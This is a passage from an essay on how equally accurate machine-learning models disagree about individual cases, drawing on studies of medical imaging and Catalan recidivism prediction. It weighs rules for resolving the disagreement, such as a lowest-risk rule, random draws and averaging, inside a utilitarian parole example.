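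He also concedes that his focus on the learning step makes the program look more neutral than it was. The images came from letters that passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York, and somebody had to judge that these images were representative enough. The designers noted that the program failed on some writing styles missing from its examples. If it had sorted the nation's mail, people who wrote their digits unusually might have waited longer for their letters.

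Sterkenburg's reply works for crystals and digits because beliefs about them aren't value judgments, but it works much less well for a program that learns ethics. Someone could narrow down MedEthEx's 16,384 possibilities by assuming that if a doctor should try again when a patient would suffer some harm from refusing treatment, she should also try again when the harm would be greater, other things being equal. Like the chemist's belief, this is a belief about the subject matter, but here the subject matter is what doctors ought to do. Most people would accept the assumption, but a strict defender of patients' right to refuse might not, at least for patients who understand the danger.

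So whether beliefs can fill the gap without bringing in ethics depends on what the program learns about. Jeremy's makers wrote its theory into the code, so a version of Jeremy that learned to predict Ben's feelings would need assumptions about Ben, not about morality. A program that learned utilitarianism from examples of utilitarian verdicts would be an intermediate case. Its designers would need beliefs about what utilitarians think, but they could hold those beliefs without being utilitarians themselves.

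### Equally accurate models that disagree

The digit program's starting numbers seem to be a clear case of a pick. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues measured what can depend on such numbers in medicine. For each combination of five kinds of medical image and four neural network designs, they trained 50 models that differed only in the random starting numbers of the last layer.

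In every combination, some images received different diagnoses from different models. The share was 1.2 per cent for one design used on blood cell images and 50 per cent for another used on breast ultrasound scans. So for half of those breast scans, at least one of the 50 seeds would have changed the diagnosis.

Lockfisch and colleagues call the models equally valid because all but two of the thousand were statistically indistinguishable from the best model of the same kind. This is a weak sense of "equally valid". The final test included only 156 breast scans, so few that for one design a model that got 9.6 per cent of its answers wrong counted as indistinguishable from others that got up to about 20 per cent wrong. When the team compared models image by image, they found many more differences. For one design reading abdominal scans, only 12 per cent of the rival models were indistinguishable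 from the best on the test images under this comparison. Some of these models were probably better than others, and a larger test might have shown which.

*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) reports the largest recent test on decisions about people's freedom. (This is Ashwin Singh, not the Singh who wrote the Kantian program.) Prisons in Catalonia have used a program called RisCanvi since 2009 to help assess whether prisoners will reoffend. Singh and Castillo examined some 17,500 releases between 2010 and 2019, counting people as reoffenders if they returned to prison for a new crime within five years. They built simple scoring models from 43 facts about each prisoner, such as education and age at the first offence, and tested them on the 1,881 people released in 2019.

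They collected 78 models with similar accuracy on the earlier cases and similar differences in error rates between groups such as men and women. The models gave quite different weights to the 43 facts, but two models chosen at random still made the same prediction about a random person 91 per cent of the time. All 78 agreed about nearly 70 per cent of the people. For the other 560 or so, the prediction depended on which model was used.

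The models could have agreed much less. Two models that are each wrong about 30 people in 100 can disagree about as many as 60 of the 100 if they are never wrong about the same person. These models mostly made the same mistakes, and disagreed mainly about people near the borderline. Singh and Castillo suggest that their extra requirements, such as the rule that progress in rehabilitation can never raise a prisoner's score, may have increased agreement. They also note that earlier researchers often found much more disagreement, including in data from the American program COMPAS.

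An average of 91 per cent is little comfort to Gus, who is near the borderline. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes the same problem for a loan applicant whom one model rejects and an equally accurate model would accept. The lender can't explain the refusal by pointing to the model's accuracy.

The lender may not have wronged anyone. Lockfisch and colleagues cite Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, who hold that an isolated arbitrary decision isn't wrong in itself, but may be wrong when people have a right to something better. Patients arguably have such a right, and prisoners presumably do too.

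### Rules for settling the disagreement

An institution with 78 models can use more than one of them. Singh and Castillo compared several ways of combining them, such as taking a vote among the models or drawing one at random for each prisoner. They propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any model assigns, so that the program predicts a new crime only if all 78 models do.

This lowest-risk rule had the best balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentage of reoffenders and the percentage of non-reoffenders that a program classifies correctly. The table compares the rule with a single scoring model built without the search for equal error rates. It shows the published error rates as approximate numbers of people.

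| | Single model | Lowest-risk rule |
|---|---|---|
| People wrongly expected to reoffend | 574 | 371 |
| Reoffenders missed | 93 | 170 |
| Total mistakes | 667 | 541 |

The rule raises about 203 fewer false alarms than the single model but misses about 77 more reoffenders. It is therefore better if missing a reoffender is less than about 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm (203/77). A prison governor who thinks a missed reoffender is five times as bad should prefer the single model.

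Singh and Castillo don't claim that their rule is neutral. They defend it with the legal principle that doubts should count in favour of the accused, and they acknowledge that it sacrifices some public safety. Part of the rule's success also comes from offsetting a bias in the training data. For the most recent years, they could identify people who had reoffended but couldn't yet be sure that anyone hadn't, so they included only the reoffenders. Models trained on too many reoffenders tend to overpredict crime, and always taking the lowest score corrects for that.

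Drawing a model at random for each prisoner avoids taking sides over m, at least openly. But two prisoners with identical records could then get different predictions, and Singh and Castillo cite research in which people disliked such draws. In medicine, Lockfisch and colleagues favour letting the models answer only when they all agree and sending the other cases to a doctor. That makes the answers more reliable, although on chest X-rays the models sometimes agreed on a wrong answer. It also takes up doctors' time, and a hospital has to decide how much of that time the added reliability is worth.

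In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel (2026) proposes that organisations using such systems should at least receive information about conflicting predictions, so that they can judge whether an output is reliable enough for a particular person. A parole board would then know that the models disagree about Gus, but it would still have to decide whether to grant him parole.

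### What a utilitarian program could do

A program that applies an ethical theory may have an advantage over the parole board, because its theory may determine how to handle the disagreement. Suppose a utilitarian program has to advise on Gus's release. Freedom is worth 10 units to him, and a new crime would do 40 units of harm to everyone else. Release is right if 10 − 40p is above zero, where p is the probability of a new crime, so p has to be below 25 per cent.

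One model puts p at 20 per cent and another at 34 per cent. The program would recommend release if it used only the first model and prison if it used only the second. But if the models are equally credible, a program that maximises expected utility should average their estimates rather than choose between them. The average is 27 per cent, so it should recommend prison. The lowest-risk rule would use 20 per cent and recommend release. Many people will think that rule fairer, but a programmer who adds it to a utilitarian program adds a principle about the benefit of the doubt that her client didn't ask for.

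Averaging the models settles the matter only if the programmer knows how much weight each one deserves. Suppose there are six models in two groups: four closely related ones that give 20 per cent, and two built differently that give 34 per cent. Weighting each model equally gives (4 × 20 + 2 × 34) / 6, or about 24.7 per cent, and Gus goes free. Weighting the two groups equally gives 27 per cent, and he stays in prison. The newspaper's two draws differ in the same way, with candidates in place of models.

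This time, though, the better count depends on how often the four related models make the same mistakes. If they always do, they are hardly more informative than one, and the program should count by family. If their mistakes are largely independent, it should give more weight to the number of models. A programmer can check this against past cases, and a Kantian and a utilitarian who look at the same cases should reach the same answer. If there are too few cases to tell, a designer who thinks that prisons hold too many people has a reason to count by model, and an order for a utilitarian program doesn't forbid it.
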